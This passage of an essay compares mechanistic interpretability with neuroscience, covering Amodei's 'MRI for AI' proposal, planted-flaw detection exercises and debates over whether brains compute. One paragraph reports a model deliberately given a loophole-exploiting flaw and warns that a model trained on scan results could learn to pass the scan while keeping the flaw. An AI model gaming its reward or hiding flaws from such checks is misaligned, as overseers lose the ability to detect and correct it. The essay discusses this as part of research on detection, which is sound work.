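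In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view, that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. The small networks that add numbers are evidence for this view, since one formula described one of them very well. Extracting such explanations from large language models remains a hope, and leading teams have since made complete explanation a lower priority.

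### A brain scan for AI

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, draws a much more optimistic comparison. He hopes for an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would probably find most of a model's serious problems, such as a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use scans, to diagnose a problem, treat it and check whether the treatment worked. Amodei bet strongly that researchers would develop such a check-up within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

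The essay offers some early evidence from an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei also warns against training a model directly on the results of a scan, because the model might learn to produce a clean scan without losing the flaw, and the scan would no longer be an independent check.

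Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that a real MRI scanner can detect blood flow and show which brain areas are associated with a task, but cannot follow a thought from neuron to neuron, so they think the analogy supports their own approach. This is a fair objection to Amodei's hope for a scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model, but a weaker objection to the check-up, because a doctor can find a tumour without knowing how the brain thinks.

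Doctors can diagnose patients from brain scans because they have compared many scans with what later happened to the patients. AI developers have few models whose faults they know for certain. They can create more by planting faults, but faults that arise naturally during training may look different inside the model. A test that finds every planted fault could therefore miss a natural one. Anthropic's later work on monitors is closer to this kind of diagnosis than to a complete account of how a model works.

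### Is the learning rule the best explanation?

Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. People understand the code well, but nobody can explain in similar detail how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. They conclude that, at least for now, the best way to understand a network is through its architecture, goal and learning rule.

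Their argument depends on how far knowledge can be compressed. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play without losing. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for the board game Go. Networks that recognise everyday images have proved hard to compress below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the compressed versions are unreadable. Much of what a person or network knows is also a collection of separate facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by clowns, which nobody could work out from a general principle.

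Some scientists hope to describe the brain at a middle level, as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each neuron may be unique and shaped by a lifetime of experience. They therefore recommend studying how the brain learns. Human DNA holds at most about 6 billion bits, less than one for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so the rules for building a brain must be far more compact than a list of its connections.

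In *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), Lindsay accepts that the training images cannot be described briefly. But only certain sets of weights work well, and those sets may share properties that allow a shorter description of the trained network.

Lillicrap and Kording also suggest that people with a real understanding of powerful networks could write one directly, without training it. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah says that researchers understand some parts of networks well enough to write the weights by hand, as Cammarata's team did. Nobody has done this for an entire network that plays Go or writes text.

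A network's wiring, goal and learning rule also do not determine the mechanism it learns. Lappalainen and colleagues' 50 fly models shared all three, but their T4c neurons did not all prefer the same direction of motion, so nobody could have predicted a given model's preference from those three facts alone. This is a serious gap for anyone who needs to know whether a particular AI model is safe.

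The recommendation to study learning is also harder to follow for brains than for artificial networks. Engineers know how artificial networks learn because they wrote the rules. In Brain Inspired's *BI 219 Xaq Pitkow*, Pitkow, a computational neuroscientist, calls learning the biggest hole in neuroscience and says that researchers don't know the brain's learning rules because they cannot yet measure them. Studying learning may still be the better plan despite this gap.

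### Does the brain compute anything?

All of these positions assume that "what does this circuit compute?" has an answer. In *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?*, published by The Transmitter on 2 December 2026, Pitkow, the psychologist Luiz Pessoa and the philosopher Luis Favela debated whether scientists should describe brain activity as computation at all.

One reason for doubt is that a computation depends on what the signals stand for, and no instrument measures that. For example, the same neuron can compute "and" under one reading of its signals and "or" under another, and every recording and intervention would be the same in both cases. If nothing outside the neuron determines what its signals mean, the question of which it really computes is badly posed.

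The usual reply is that a system's links to the outside world often settle what it computes. A cash register's keys and display show which of its voltages stand for which numbers. In the fly, the position of the bump of activity follows the direction the animal faces, so researchers can say that the circuit adds up turns. The question is harder to settle in the middle of a cortex or a language model, where a signal may be many steps from anything a researcher can observe outside the system.

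Another reply is to stop looking for a single correct description. Pitkow says researchers are trying to find a class of equivalent explanations that share some properties. On this view, "and" and "or" are two descriptions of the same mechanism, and choosing between them would add nothing. The Clock and the Pizza are not equivalent, because they predict different scores for numbers on opposite sides of the dial, so an experiment can tell them apart.

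The question may also be vague because scientists have not agreed on what would count as an answer. Thompson argues in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that much of the controversy over using deep networks as models of the brain is about what counts as progress, which nobody can judge without first choosing a goal.

Bence Ölveczky, whose laboratory studied the rats and songbirds with silenced brain areas, has come to doubt the usual goal of breaking brain systems down into simple operations. In The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026), Ölveczky recalls how satisfying it was to do this for the retina and the finch's song system. Researchers have not managed to do the same for many complex behaviours, and Ölveczky suggests that explaining them may require a new concept of "understanding". Ba (2025),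 in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, observes that mechanistic theories seem to have become harder to find as neuroscientists have moved away from tightly controlled experiments. The difficulty may therefore come partly from the cortex and partly from the behaviours that researchers now try to explain.
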